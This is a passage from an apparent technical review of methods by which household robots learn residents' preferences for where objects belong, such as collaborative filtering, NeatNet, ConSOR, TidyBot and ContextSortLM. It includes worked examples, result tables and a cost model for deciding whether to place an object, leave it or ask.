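The first part penalises wrong predictions. The second keeps every number near zero unless the ratings support a larger one, so when the robot knows little about a resident, its predictions for them will be close to those for the average person.

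### One prediction by hand

Suppose each list has only one number, which happens to separate people who group foods they eat together from people who group foods of the same kind. The average rating is 0.40, and this resident's b_person is −0.05. The robot sees that the resident keeps pasta and tomato sauce on the same shelf, which counts as a rating of 1. For that pair, b_pair is 0.25 and s is 0.8. Without t, the prediction would be 0.40 − 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.60. If we ignore the penalty on large numbers, t must be 0.5 to make up the missing 0.40, because 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

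The robot can now predict ratings for a jar of peanut butter that it has never seen in this home. The last column is for a neighbour who has the same b_person but prefers to keep similar foods together. All the figures are invented.

| Pair | Prediction without s · t | s | This resident, t = 0.5 | Neighbour, t = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peanut butter and bread | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Peanut butter and jam | 0.55 | −0.5 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

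A robot that used only the averages would put the peanut butter beside the jam in both homes. Comparing this resident with other people would lead it to put the jar with the bread instead, because people who keep pasta with its sauce, as this resident does, also tend to keep peanut butter with bread.

Abdo and colleagues found this kind of pattern in their grocery data. The pairs whose lists were closest to the list for pasta and tomato sauce included pancakes and maple syrup, and cereal and honey, although nobody had given the system information about people eating these foods together.

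### From pairs to shelves

The predicted ratings for pairs of objects can conflict. A resident may want pasta with rice and pasta with tomato sauce, but not rice with tomato sauce. Abdo and colleagues divide the objects into groups so that the pairs split between groups have the smallest total rating.

Suppose the ratings are 0.9 for pasta and rice, 0.8 for pasta and sauce, and 0.2 for rice and sauce, and the robot has two shelves to fill. Putting the sauce on its own shelf cuts lines worth 1.0 (0.8 + 0.2). Separating the rice cuts lines worth 1.1, and separating the pasta cuts lines worth 1.7, so the sauce goes on its own. Putting everything on one shelf would cut nothing, so the method must first choose the number of groups. It estimates this from the pattern of ratings, up to the number of shelves available. Finding the best division is impractical when there are many objects, so the researchers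 use a faster approximation called spectral clustering.

The method rates objects only in pairs, which Ramachandruni and colleagues consider a limitation. When someone packs four lunches with one apple and one sandwich in each, an apple belongs with one sandwich but not with the other three, and a single rating for "apple and sandwich" can't represent that.

### Objects that nobody has rated

If a resident buys something that isn't in the table, the robot has no ratings to compare. Abdo and colleagues use the product categories of online shops instead. Robohub's *Watch this service robot predict your organizing preferences* (2016) gives the example of cake mix, which a robot can learn to put with flour because shops list both under baking.

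Two products count as similar if they share a category far down the shop's category tree. Their similarity is the depth of their lowest shared category divided by the average depth of the two products. In the researchers' example, canned tuna is at depth 2 and canned beans are at depth 3. They share only the category "canned foods", at depth 1, so their similarity is 1/2.5, or 0.4.

The robot then predicts the rating of a new object n with a familiar object k from other objects l that the resident's column already covers:

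rating(n, k) = sim(n, k) + weighted average of [rating(l, k) − sim(l, k)]

The weights are the similarities between n and each l. Suppose almond butter is new, with a similarity of 0.8 to peanut butter and 0.4 to jam, and all three have a similarity of 0.3 to bread. This resident keeps peanut butter with bread but jam apart from it. The predicted rating for almond butter and bread is

0.3 + [0.8 × (1 − 0.3) + 0.4 × (0 − 0.3)] / 1.2 = 0.67

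The resident's own habits therefore still count, even for an object that nobody has rated. The system combines predictions based on several shops' categories, giving more weight to those that best predict the resident's known ratings. This helped with rice, because one shop's categories didn't connect it to any rated object, but those of two other shops connected it to pasta.

### How the predictions improved with more known ratings

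For the toys, 15 people sorted 26 objects into as many as six boxes. For the groceries, more than 1,200 people took an online survey about 22 kinds of food. They answered "no", "maybe" or "yes" when asked whether they would put two kinds on the same shelf. Each person rated only 28 to 36 pairs, so about 16 per cent of the table of ratings was filled.

The researchers hid some of a person's ratings and predicted them from the rest. The number of known ratings ranged from 50 to 300 for toys and from 4 to 20 for groceries. The F-scores below run from 0 to 1. A higher score means that a method finds more of the cases where each answer is correct and gives that answer wrongly less often. The comparison method predicts the average rating for each pair, regardless of the person.

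| Test | Collaborative filtering | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Toys, F-score for pairs | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Toys, every box exactly right, 300 of 325 pairs known | 80% | 56% |
| Groceries, F-score for pairs, 20 pairs known | 0.63 | 0.45 |

The almost perfect toy scores may be too high, because the system may have been matching people with themselves. To get a larger table, the researchers made 50 partial copies of each person's ratings, each with a random 78 of the 325 pairs. They describe hiding ratings in the column being tested, but they don't mention removing the other copies of the same person.

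The grocery results are lower but more believable. With four known ratings, the average error was above 0.25 for 80 of the 179 pairs in the survey. With 16 or more, this number fell to 21. Most of the remaining mistakes were between "maybe" and either "yes" or "no", rather than between "yes" and "no". Eight known pairs chosen to cover different kinds of preference gave an F-score of 0.6, while it took at least 12 randomly chosen pairs to do as well. Predicting the average rating for everyone did not become more accurate with more known ratings, because that method doesn't use them.

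The system's predictions for a food also improved steadily as more people rated pairs that included it.

For toys that nobody had rated, the system used the shop categories to choose the right box 83 per cent of the time. For new groceries, the F-score was 0.61, about the same as for familiar ones. These figures exclude a torch, bread and sweets, which the system couldn't place because the categories didn't link them to anything the people had rated.

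In the robot trial, another 15 people each organised 17 groceries on up to six shelves. In each of 25 runs, the researchers recreated one person's shelves, took two objects off and had a robot put them back. It chose the right shelf for 82 per cent of the objects, sometimes correctly choosing an empty one. With only 50 placements, the true rate could plausibly be from about 70 to 90 per cent. The task was also easier because the researchers told the robot what was on the shelves, markers identified the two objects on the table, and 15 of the 17 objects were already in place.

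### Which drawer, and not just which neighbours

Abdo and colleagues' method sorts objects into groups but treats the shelves as interchangeable. That is reasonable for a bookcase but not for a kitchen, where milk has to go in the fridge and a ladle may not fit in a shallow drawer. *Learning User's Preferred Household Organization via Collaborative Filtering Methods* (Brawner and Littman, 2016) extended the approach to account for specific places.

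The researchers listed 111 items that at least 85 per cent of the people they asked had at home. They showed each of four kitchens from Cha and colleagues' dataset to about 25 people and asked them to assign every item to a numbered drawer, cabinet, counter, fridge or freezer.

One of their methods keeps the pairwise ratings and puts an item wherever its best companion is. The other, called a factorisation machine, scores an item and a place directly. It gives a weight w and a list of numbers v to each person, item, place and type of place, such as "high cabinet" or "drawer". The score is

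w₀ + Σ wᵢ + Σ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

where the first sum covers the person, item, place and type in question, and the second covers every pair of them. In Brawner and Littman's coding, 0 means the right place and 1 the wrong one, so the robot chooses the place with the lowest score.

Suppose the robot has data showing that a resident keeps the spatula in drawer 7. Training adjusts that drawer's list to fit the spatula's. People in other homes usually keep whisks with spatulas, so the whisk's list is similar to the spatula's and the whisk also scores well in drawer 7. The robot doesn't need to compare drawer 7 with drawers in other kitchens.

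Brawner and Littman trained the methods on three kitchens and tested them on the fourth, with 0, 28, 56 or 83 of each person's items already known. When no items were known, only the methods that used the type of place did much better than random guessing, because the others could not tell one unfamiliar drawer from another. Once some items were known, averaging the pairwise and direct scores worked best. The researchers also let the robot ask about items when its scores were too uncertain.

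This suggests that collaborative filtering is of little use on a robot's first day without general information about places, but becomes useful after the robot has found some of the resident's things. However, 28 known items is a quarter of the items in the kitchen, and the participants were arranging kitchens they had never cooked in.

### A resident's style as a short list of numbers

A shelf number isn't precise enough for laying a table, where the fork has to go on the correct side of the plate. *My House, My Rules* (Kapelyukh and Johns, 2021) presents NeatNet, a neural network that predicts the position of each object. NeatNet still compares a resident with other people, but it learns which features of an arrangement to compare.

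NeatNet represents a scene as a graph that links every object to all the others. Each object's node has numbers for what the object is and where it is. The network's encoder updates each node using a weighted sum of the others, with learned weights. It may learn, for example, that the plate matters more than the lamp for judging where a fork should be. The encoder then adds up the nodes and compresses the result into a preference vector, a short list of numbers that describes the resident's style. If the robot has seen several scenes by the same resident, NeatNet averages their vectors.

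The other part, the decoder, receives the preference vector and a set of objects without their positions, and has to put each object back where it was. Because the vector is too short to store every position separately, the network does best by storing facts that affect many objects at once, such as whether the person is left-handed.

Kapelyukh and Johns train both parts together to minimise

‖predicted positions − actual positions‖² + β · KL

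The encoder gives each person a range of plausible vectors rather than a single one, with a mean and a variance for each number. The KL term measures how far this range is from a standard bell curve centred on zero. For one number with mean m and variance v, it is ½(m² + v − 1 − ln v), which is 0 if m is 0 and v is 1, and 2.3 if m is 2 and v is 0.25. The term discourages the network from giving each training person an isolated spot. People with similar styles then have overlapping ranges, and a new resident who falls between them still gets a sensible arrangement. The researchers set β to only 0.01 for realistic scenes so that the network could fit individuals closely.

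For real objects, NeatNet starts from word embeddings, which are similar for words that appear in similar contexts, such as "salt" and "pepper". Another small network extracts the information in them that is useful for tidying. NeatNet can therefore place an object that nobody in the training data had, provided it has a name.

### What eight people thought of the results

Kapelyukh and Johns collected arrangements from 75 people, who dragged objects around simulated scenes for about five minutes each. They trained NeatNet on 67 people's arrangements and tested it on those of the other eight. The four scenes were a dining table, an office desk, and two abstract scenes in which people lined up blocks by either shape or colour.

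In the first experiment, NeatNet took a test participant's arrangement of a scene, compressed it into a preference vector and rebuilt the arrangement from that vector. The participant then rated how tidy the result seemed from 0 to 10, with no fixed standard.

| Method | Abstract 1 | Abstract 2 | Dining table | Office desk | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeatNet | 8.75 | 8.25 | 9.12 | 8.90 | 8.76 |
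| Copy of the person's own arrangement | 8.75 | 7.50 | 8.60 | 9.18 | 8.51 |
| Neat arrangement, not personal | – | – | 6.98 | 7.82 | 7.40 |
| NeatNet without the personal vector | 4.50 | 3.75 | 2.58 | 3.70 | 3.63 |
| Average position of each object | 3.25 | 3.00 | 2.34 | 2.22 | 2.70 |

Some people preferred NeatNet's arrangement to their own. Kapelyukh and Johns suggest that people place objects slightly carelessly and that the network corrects this using what it has learned from others. That is plausible, but the average scores differed by only 0.25, which is weak evidence with eight raters whose scores varied by about a point.

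The drop from 8.76 to 3.63 shows that NeatNet depends on its personal vector, but it overstates the value of personalising, because without the vector the network produced untidy arrangements that suited hardly anyone. A better comparison is with the method in the third row, which learned the usual distances between objects from the training people and produced neat arrangements that were the same for everyone. On the dining table and desk, NeatNet scored about 1.6 points higher than this method, and all the test people ranked it higher.

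The next experiment is closer to what a tidying robot needs to do. The researchers hid the position of one object on a test person's dining table from NeatNet, which had to predict where the person had put it. The table gives the average error in centimetres.

| Method | Cup | Fork | Knife | Plate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeatNet | 5.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Average position | 11.4 | 15.1 | 13.5 | 1.6 | 10.4 |
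| NeatNet without the personal vector | 13.2 | 15.0 | 13.4 | 2.9 | 11.1 |
| Random position | 26.7 | 15.8 | 16.0 | 7.1 | 16.4 |

The pattern fits the idea that personal information helps where people differ. Nearly everyone put the plate in the same place, so the average position did slightly better than NeatNet. But if some people put the fork on the left and others on the right, the average falls in between and is a bad guess. When the researchers plotted the preference vectors for the dining scene, left-handed and right-handed people formed separate clusters. However, a robot that can see where someone put the knife has a strong clue to where the fork goes, and few objects in a pantry predict each other's positions so well.

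Kapelyukh and Johns also tested objects that were absent from all the training scenes. NeatNet scored 9.16 for placing a laptop on the office desk. A method that put the laptop next to the most similar object scored 1.70, because that object was the desktop computer, which stood under the desk. Averaging the positions of the three most similar objects scored 7.80. In an abstract scene, NeatNet continued a row arranged by size when it placed a blue box larger than any it had been trained on. It scored 8.10, while the three-object average scored 4.22. The researchers gave the network each abstract block's size, colour and shape directly, so only the laptop tested the word embeddings.

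### From one scene to another

The last experiment tested whether a person's style carries over between scenes. NeatNet received a test person's arrangement of one abstract scene and had to arrange the other for them.

| Method | Average rating out of 10 |
|---|---|
| NeatNet | 9.65 |
| Position based on the three most similar objects in the first scene | 6.94 |
| Copy of a random training person's arrangement | 5.88 |
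| Average position of each object | 2.17 |

The score is the highest in the paper, but the task was narrow. In both scenes, the blocks could be sorted by shape or by colour, so the network mainly had to apply the person's choice from the first scene to the second and line the blocks up neatly. Copying a random person's arrangement scored 5.88, presumably because that person had often made the same choice. The second scene was also new only for the test person, since the people in the training data had arranged both.

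Kapelyukh and Johns did not test whether the way someone arranges a dining table helps predict how they arrange their desk. Handedness probably affects both, but someone who groups food by meal may not group tools by project or keep a bathroom cabinet in any order. A household robot would need this kind of transfer between areas most, because it will often have learned the kitchen's arrangement before it first opens the bathroom cabinet.

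### Who the other people are

These studies drew on more people than most research on tidying, but few of them arranged anything real, and none arranged their own home. Most of Abdo and colleagues' participants answered questions about pairs of foods, and 30 people sorted toys or groceries. Brawner and Littman's participants labelled pictures of kitchens, and NeatNet's test group had eight people.

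The methods also need a lot of data for each kind of place. NeatNet can use word embeddings to place a new object in a familiar kind of scene, but it can't learn how people arrange bathroom cabinets if nobody in its training data has arranged one. When Ramachandruni and Chernova tested all three methods on later data, placement accuracy was between 0.23 and 0.28, compared with 0.59 for the best method. They blamed this partly on the small number of examples for each environment.

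A robot's observations of a new resident could stay on the robot, because the only outside data it needs to work out that resident's list of numbers is the lists already computed for other people. But the method improves only if some households share how they arrange their things, which carries the same privacy risks as any lasting record of a home.

Comparing households helps residents with rare habits the least. If one household in 100 keeps potatoes in the fridge, a sample of 67 has about an even chance of including none. According to *Leave No User Behind* (2021), collaborative filtering struggles to find similar people for users with unusual tastes, whom recommendation researchers call "grey sheep", and so gives them worse recommendations. *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems* (2023) adds that users who have provided little information also get worse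 recommendations. It reports that a training method that accounts for how well the system serves each person makes recommendation quality more even across users.

That can help residents whose minority habits appear in the data, but not those whose habits are missing from it. Suppose a resident arranges the pantry by the colour of the packaging. If nobody in the data does the same, none of the three numbers in Abdo and colleagues' lists will represent colour, and no value of t will fit what the robot sees. The penalty on large numbers will then pull the predictions towards the average person, who would put the peanut butter beside the jam.

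The robot could detect this by leaving a few objects whose places it knows out of its data and trying to predict their places from the rest. If other people's habits predict this resident's shelves no better than the average does, the robot should stop relying on the comparison and look more closely at how this resident has arranged the shelves. It would then put a red-lidded jar with the tomato tins and the paprika, even if no one else in the data would look for it there.

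## Placing new objects in a partly arranged room

A robot putting shopping into a half-full fridge can infer a good deal about where things belong from the food already there, even without data on other people's fridges. It still needs some general knowledge, because a new item may be unlike anything the resident has bought before. Since 2023, researchers have mostly taken this knowledge from neural networks and language models and adapted it using the resident's own arrangements.

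In an invented example, a robot has to add a pot of yoghurt, some tomatoes and a tub of hummus to a fridge with four labelled shelves and eight items already in place. It has also seen two past arrangements, and in one of them someone had left a coffee mug beside the rice.

| Shelf | Past arrangement 1 | Past arrangement 2 | Current arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | milk, orange juice | milk, yoghurt | milk, orange juice |
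| Upper middle | cheddar, ham, yoghurt | cheddar, ham | cheddar, ham, sour cream |
| Lower middle | leftover soup | leftover rice, coffee mug | leftover curry |
| Bottom | carrots, tomatoes | carrots, lettuce | carrots, lettuce |

Suppose the resident now wants the yoghurt and the hummus on the upper middle shelf and the tomatoes at the bottom. The hummus is the hardest to place, because the robot has never seen any in this fridge.

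### Finding the right group for the hummus

ConSOR (Ramachandruni et al., 2023) uses only the current arrangement. It describes each item with three sets of numbers. The first is a word embedding for the kind of object, taken from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge. The second identifies the shelf the item is on, or the work surface if it has not been placed yet. The third distinguishes items of the same kind, such as two cartons of milk. ConSOR puts an imaginary "null" object on any empty shelf so that the description includes that shelf.

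A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, then revises each item's numbers based on those of all the other items, so the hummus's numbers depend on what else is in the fridge and how the resident has grouped the items. The same tub would get different numbers in a fridge where every shelf holds one item of each kind.

During training, the network learns to give similar numbers to items that end up in the same container. It does this by comparing three items at a time and minimising

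max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

Here a and p are items from the same container, n is an item from another, d is the distance between two items' numbers, and m is the required margin. Suppose the hummus and the cheddar share a shelf in the finished fridge, and the milk is on a different one. If the hummus is 0.4 from the cheddar and 0.7 from the milk, a margin of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.2, so training moves the hummus closer to the cheddar or further from the milk. The penalty is zero once the hummus is at least 0.5 further from the milk than from the cheddar.

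To place a new item, ConSOR averages the numbers that represent the items on each shelf and picks the shelf whose average points in the direction most similar to the new item's. Suppose each item has only two numbers. Cheddar is at (0.8, 0.6), ham at (1, 0) and sour cream at (0.6, 0.8), so their shelf averages about (0.8, 0.47). If the new item is hummus at (0.96, 0.28), its similarity to that shelf is 0.97, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Milk at (0, 1) and orange juice at (−0.6, 0.8) give the top shelf a similarity of −0.04, so ConSOR puts the hummus with the cheddar.

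The researchers generated training scenes from 28 kinds of household object and tested ConSOR on ten other kinds, including mugs, ladles and watering cans. Each scene followed one of four schemes, but the training data did not identify which. It contained only the finished scene and a version with some objects removed. The table gives the share of test scenes in which ConSOR placed every object correctly.

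| Scheme | Basis for the grouping | Familiar kinds of object | New kinds of object |
|---|---|---|---|
| By kind | WordNet, a database of word meanings | 99% | 99% |
| By shop department | Walmart's product categories | 99% | 91% |
| By what a person can do with it | six labels from an existing dataset | 98% | 97% |
| One of everything per container | a fixed rule | 100% | 100% |

With new objects, ConSOR's result fell most for the scheme based on shop departments, probably because Walmart's categories differ most from the knowledge in ConceptNet. In some of the failed scenes, ConSOR seemed to mix two schemes, putting objects of the same kind in separate containers when they belonged together.

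These scores show that the network can recognise a scheme from its training and extend it to new objects. But a program generated every scene from a consistent rule, and the fridge above has no such rule. Its resident keeps ham with sour cream but keeps sour cream apart from milk. When Ramachandruni and Chernova later tested ConSOR on arrangements by real people, it got only about a third of placements right.

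### When the fridge is nearly empty

When the resident has just cleaned out the fridge, ConSOR has little information about where to put the food. Even if it correctly infers that the yoghurt and hummus belong together and the tomatoes belong apart, an empty fridge with four shelves offers 4 × 3 = 12 ways to give each group its own shelf, and there is no reason in the current arrangement to prefer any of them. If the carrots are already on the bottom shelf, the tomatoes can join them, but the yoghurt and hummus could still go on any of the other three shelves.

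A single carton of milk on the top shelf is consistent with all four of ConSOR's schemes, so even the grouping is in doubt. The shelves add little information, because ConSOR's code for a shelf only distinguishes it from the others and doesn't indicate that one of them is a vegetable drawer.

Ramachandruni and Chernova saw a similar pattern in the other methods they tested. In sparsely filled furniture, the methods were better at deciding which objects belonged together than at choosing the right surface. The difference disappeared once about eight objects were in place, when few surfaces were still empty and putting an object with the right group usually meant putting it on the right surface. If a fridge is empty, its past arrangements can still show where things belong, for example if the milk has always been on the top shelf and the carrots at the bottom.

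### From a few examples to a written rule

Wu and colleagues' TidyBot, also from 2023, starts with a few example placements that the resident gives as text. It rewrites them as code, with a list of objects, a list of places and one command for each placement. A language model then completes a comment that summarises the code. In the researchers' example, a resident puts a yellow shirt and white socks in the drawer and a dark purple shirt and a black shirt in the closet. From this, the model produces the rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark-coloured ones in the closet.

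A second request to the model contains this summary, the new objects and the available places, but not the original examples. The model completes the command for each new object. For past arrangement 1, a good summary might be "drinks on the top shelf, sandwich fillings and yoghurt on the upper middle, leftovers on the lower middle, vegetables at the bottom". This would put all three new items, including the hummus, where the resident wants them.

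To test the method, Wu and colleagues wrote 96 scenarios set in living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and pantries. Each had two to five places, with two example objects and two new objects for each place.

| What the language model worked from | New objects placed correctly |
|---|---|
| Common sense, without the examples | 45.6% |
| The examples, without a summary | 78.5% |
| Its own summary of the examples | 91.2% |
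| A person's summary of the examples | 97.5% |

Without a summary, the model often chose places that were sensible in general but inconsistent with the examples. When it first summarised the examples as a rule, its accuracy rose by almost 13 percentage points. The error rate was 8.8 per cent with the model's summaries and 2.5 per cent with a person's, so better summaries would have removed most of the remaining errors.

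The most common fault was a summary that just listed the example objects. An older version of the language model did this more often, and its accuracy was 84 per cent on the examples but 76 per cent on new objects. Some summaries merged places, turning "top drawer" and "bottom drawer" into "drawers". If a rule for the fridge put dairy "on the upper shelves", the robot would have to guess which shelf.

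Wu and colleagues used a version of GPT-3, so their exact figures are out of date. Their scenarios were also tidier than most homes, because each had a clear sorting rule. Ramachandruni and Chernova compared real people's fridges with fridges arranged by such rules and found that the real ones varied more, both between people and between arrangements by the same person.

### TidyBot on a real floor

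The researchers then built a wheeled robot with one arm to clear objects off a floor. They set up eight scenes, each with ten new objects, and ran the robot three times in each. It put 85 per cent of the 240 objects in the right place, taking 15 to 20 seconds per object.

The language model's choice of place caused none of the failures. The overhead cameras located 92.5 per cent of the objects. Of those, the robot recognised the right category for 95.5 per cent and completed the movement for 96.2 per cent. The product of these three figures is the overall success rate of 85 per cent.

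The written rule also made recognition easier. CLIP, the program that matched camera images to words, had to choose only among the categories in the summary, such as "clothing" or "fruit". When Wu and colleagues instead gave it the names of all the objects in the scene, its accuracy on the same images fell from 95.5 to 70.7 per cent. So a robot following a rule about sandwich fillings may not need to identify hummus as hummus, as long as it recognizes it as a sandwich filling.

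The trial avoided some of the difficulty of a real home because the researchers programmed in the positions of the shelves, bins and other containers, and the robot relied on cameras above the room. Stanford's *This robot learns to clean your space just the way you like* reports that TidyBot had more trouble with new spaces than with new objects, and could fail when it met an unfamiliar drawer in a strange position. Jeannette Bohg, one of the researchers, recalled that the robot tried to pick up a visitor during a demonstration.

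### Rules that allow more than one place

TidyBot's written rule works well if the examples agree. The two past arrangements of the fridge differ in where the yoghurt goes. A rule based on only one of them overfits by treating the details of one occasion as a lasting preference, while a very short summary of both overgeneralises.

| Rule | Yoghurt | Tomatoes | Hummus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects listed from past arrangement 1 | upper middle | bottom | no rule |
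| Objects listed from past arrangement 2 | top | no rule | no rule |
| "Dairy on top, vegetables at the bottom, other food in the middle" | top | bottom | either middle shelf |
| Merged list of groups and their places | top or upper middle | bottom | upper middle |

A robot following the short summary would also put a new block of cheddar on the top shelf, although the resident has always kept cheddar with the ham. Ramachandruni and Chernova saw this kind of error when they tested APRICOT without the questions it normally asks the resident. That version wrote a single description of each resident's preferences and tended to crowd similar objects together.

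Their own method, ContextSortLM (2025), produces something like the last row of the table. A language model first writes rules for each past arrangement separately, much as TidyBot does. A separate request then merges these rules into one list in JSON, a text format for structured data. Joining the rules end to end would give the robot two conflicting instructions for the yoghurt. The merged list prioritizes which objects belong together and can give a group several acceptable places.

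ContextSortLM then rewrites the current arrangement as a series of placement commands, adds the merged list, and prompts the language model to continue with commands for the new objects. In the fridge, the list would allow the yoghurt on either of two shelves. Because the sour cream is now on the upper middle shelf, the model would probably put the yoghurt beside it. The hummus matches the group of sandwich fillings, whose only place is that shelf.

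This flexibility is useful when a resident accepts several places for an object, but the merged list can't distinguish that from a change of mind. If the yoghurt was on the top shelf a year ago and has been on the upper middle shelf every week since, the list could still allow both.

Collin and Ayub matched ContextSortLM's average accuracy without using a language model. They trained a small network for each resident on only that person's past arrangements. Each network starts untrained and learns which objects and surfaces go together in one home. It would therefore have no basis for placing the hummus, whereas a language model's training text mentions hummus many times.

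### Working from pictures

All three methods need a list of what is on each shelf. *RoboTidy* includes a sorting step that makes the list itself, so the resident doesn't have to describe anything. A vision-language model scans the containers and records which object is in which container, along with details such as material. A language model turns these pairs into rules. For each new object, it then chooses a container and one of four actions: place the object, toss it, open the container or close it. For the fridge, the result might begin with opening the door and then placing the hummus on the upper middle shelf.

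The method chose an acceptable container for 92.7 per cent of objects from the scene alone, and for 94.6 per cent when it also had two examples for each container. The small difference suggests that the containers' contents can replace most of what a resident would have said. However, the researchers decided in advance which containers were acceptable for each object, using criteria such as safety and hygiene, so the test measures sensible sorting more than knowledge of one resident's habits. The test may also have been fairly easy, since a version of the vision-language model with half a billion parameters scored within two percentage points of one with 72 billion.

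A picture can also show preferences that a list of names leaves out. In *DegustaBot*, Newman, Gupta and colleagues (2024) studied table setting, where people may care about the colour of a cup or the exact position of a fork. They showed a vision-language model pictures of a person's past table settings and asked it to set a new table. They turned the task into multiple-choice questions because these models are poor at giving exact coordinates. They labelled each available object and drew a grid over the table. The model then chose an object, the grid squares it should cover and one of eight directions for it to point in.

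The researchers collected 995 table settings from 199 people, who chose from 125 plates, cups and pieces of cutlery, 25 of each type. Without pictures of past tables, the model picked exactly the right object 3.7 per cent of the time, about the same as choosing at random from 25. Two pictures raised this to 9 per cent, and four were no better. The pictures helped more with layout, where four reduced the average error by more than a third.

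Newman and colleagues also asked people to rate versions of their own tables in which the objects had moved slightly. From these ratings, they estimated that about half of the model's tables were close enough to the original for one person in five to accept them, but only about one in seven was close enough for most people. The models they tried, including GPT-4o, are now old, and no robot carried out the plans. The low object score still makes sense, because four dinner tables show only a few of the 125 objects. The fridge task is easier in this respect, because the robot doesn't have to choose the objects.

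### Finding a gap on the shelf

Research in 2026 has connected the choice of shelf more closely with the space available on it. In *OMAR*, Kreis, Menon and colleagues (2026) built a robot that photographs shelves from several positions and records each item's contents, packaging and orientation, and whether it is edible. These details can reveal groupings that the items' names would not, such as yoghurt, hummus and sour cream, which all come in tubs. Using several positions also helps the robot see items hidden behind others. On simulated shelves with several rows, it found 80 per cent of the items, compared with 29 per cent for an earlier method that used a single picture.

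A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then infers how the resident has organised the shelves and ranks the existing items that the new one should stand beside. If it names three, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The robot scores each free spot as

weight of the neighbour × (1 − distance / 25 cm)

If the sour cream is the best neighbour for the hummus and the cheddar is the second best, a spot 5 cm from the sour cream scores 0.53 and one 5 cm from the cheddar scores 0.20, but a spot 20 cm from the sour cream scores only 0.13. The robot therefore prefers a spot close to a good neighbour over one farther from the best neighbour. It multiplies this score by a measure of how well it can grip the item, and rejects any spot it can't reach without a collision.

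Kreis and colleagues measured how well each item suited its nearest neighbours. Their robot scored about 58 out of 100 on simulated shelves, compared with 45 to 47 for a robot that considered only whether an item would fit. No resident had chosen a correct place for the items, and other language models decided how much each kind of similarity should count, so these scores don't measure placement accuracy. Kreis and colleagues report one example on a real shelf. The scoring seems to rule out an empty shelf because it has no neighbouring items, so the robot could not start a new group there as a resident might.

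Placing each new item beside the most similar one also wastes space. Wingender, Dengler and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic- and Density-Aware Planning for Accessibility-Preserving Multi-Object Placement*, simulated a robot that receives groceries one at a time without knowing what comes next. Starting with 12 items on three shelves, a method that tried only the spots to the left and right of the most similar items added an average of 4.7 more before it could no longer place the next one, compared with 30.7 for their own method.

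Most of that improvement came from considering more spots. When the researchers let the older approach choose from the same spots as their method, it added 28.2 items. Their method also penalizes placements that block space the robot could otherwise reach, which let it add about 1.5 more items.

Wingender and colleagues score a spot by its whole neighbourhood. They add up the similarity between the new item and every item nearby, giving closer ones more weight, and a dissimilar neighbour counts against the spot. Suppose neighbours stop counting at 25 cm. On the upper middle shelf, the yoghurt would be 5 cm from the sour cream, with a similarity of 0.6, and 10 cm from the ham, with a similarity of −0.3. The score is

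0.6 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.30

On the top shelf, it would be 5 cm from the milk, with a similarity of 0.5, and 10 cm from the orange juice, with a similarity of 0.1, for a score of 0.46. The robot would choose the top shelf, against the resident's wishes. The similarities come from general word embeddings, so the robot can't learn that this resident is happy to keep ham beside dairy products.

### How the mistakes show

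A robot that relies too much on past arrangements can put unlike things together. Suppose the resident has recently swapped the vegetables and the leftovers. The merged list still gives the bottom shelf as the place for vegetables, so the robot puts the tomatoes beside the curry. Ramachandruni and Chernova found that ContextSortLM sometimes grouped dissimilar objects, particularly in crowded furniture, because it prioritized its list over the current arrangement. ConSOR, which has no such list, would put the tomatoes with the carrots. The researchers suggest combining the two approaches, using a language model to interpret past arrangements and a trained network to resolve conflicts with the current one.

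Raters in the same study accepted most variations in where objects went, but they objected to irrelevant items in places that were easy to reach or had a special purpose, such as the vegetable drawer. A resident would probably mind hummus there more than hummus beside the milk.

A robot can also spoil a working arrangement by adding an object, even if it moves nothing already there. If it puts hummus in the gap where the milk usually goes, the resident has to find another place for the next carton. If it puts yoghurt in front of leftover curry, the curry may go unnoticed until it has gone off.

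Ramachandruni and Chernova say that their method, ContextSortLM, is sensitive to stray placements, such as a coffee mug in the fridge. It may infer a rule that mugs belong with leftovers, and the robot will then put the next mug in the fridge too. They plan to make the method ignore such placements. Mistakes in the current arrangement may do less damage. When Collin and Ayub put two of ten items in the wrong places, ContextSortLM's accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points, and the accuracy of their own small network hardly changed.

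The robot can't rule out the mug by counting alone. It has seen a mug on the fridge's lower middle shelf once, but it has also seen yoghurt on the top shelf only once, and the resident chose that place for the yoghurt. The commonsense prior distinguishes the two, since most people keep yoghurt in the fridge and hardly anyone keeps mugs there. A robot that used the prior to ignore the mug would be right about this resident, but it would also wrongly ignore the glasses of someone who chills them for beer.

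## Deciding when to leave an object alone and when to ask

When a robot can't tell whether a glass in the fridge is misplaced or being chilled for beer, it can move the glass to where it probably belongs, leave it alone, or ask a resident. A wrong placement makes the object hard to find for whoever needs it. An object wrongly left out is clutter, but residents can see it and put it away. Asking interrupts someone, and a robot that asks about everything doesn't save residents any work.

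### What each mistake costs

Suppose a wrong placement costs a resident 10 minutes of searching, leaving out something that belonged elsewhere costs 2 minutes of tidying, and answering a question costs 1 minute. These costs are assumptions for the example. If p is the probability that the robot's best surface is right, and q is the probability that the object should stay where it is, the expected costs in minutes are

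place: 10 × (1 − p)

leave: 2 × (1 − q)

ask: 1

| Object | p | q | Place | Leave | Ask | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crackers on the counter | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 1.96 | 1 | place |
| Peanut butter with two likely shelves | 0.55 | 0.05 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 1 | ask |
| Open book on the sofa | 0.25 | 0.70 | 7.5 | 0.6 | 1 | leave |

With these penalties, the robot should place an object only if it is more than 90 per cent sure which surface the object belongs on. The right choice depends on the hour and the object. If everyone is asleep and the penalty for asking is 5 minutes, the robot should leave the peanut butter on the counter until morning. If the object is a bottle of heart pills and the penalty for a wrong placement is 100 minutes, the robot needs to be 99 per cent sure before it moves the bottle without asking.

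Asking looks cheap here partly because the example assumes that the resident knows the answer and that the robot understands it.

### A small network that can leave things out

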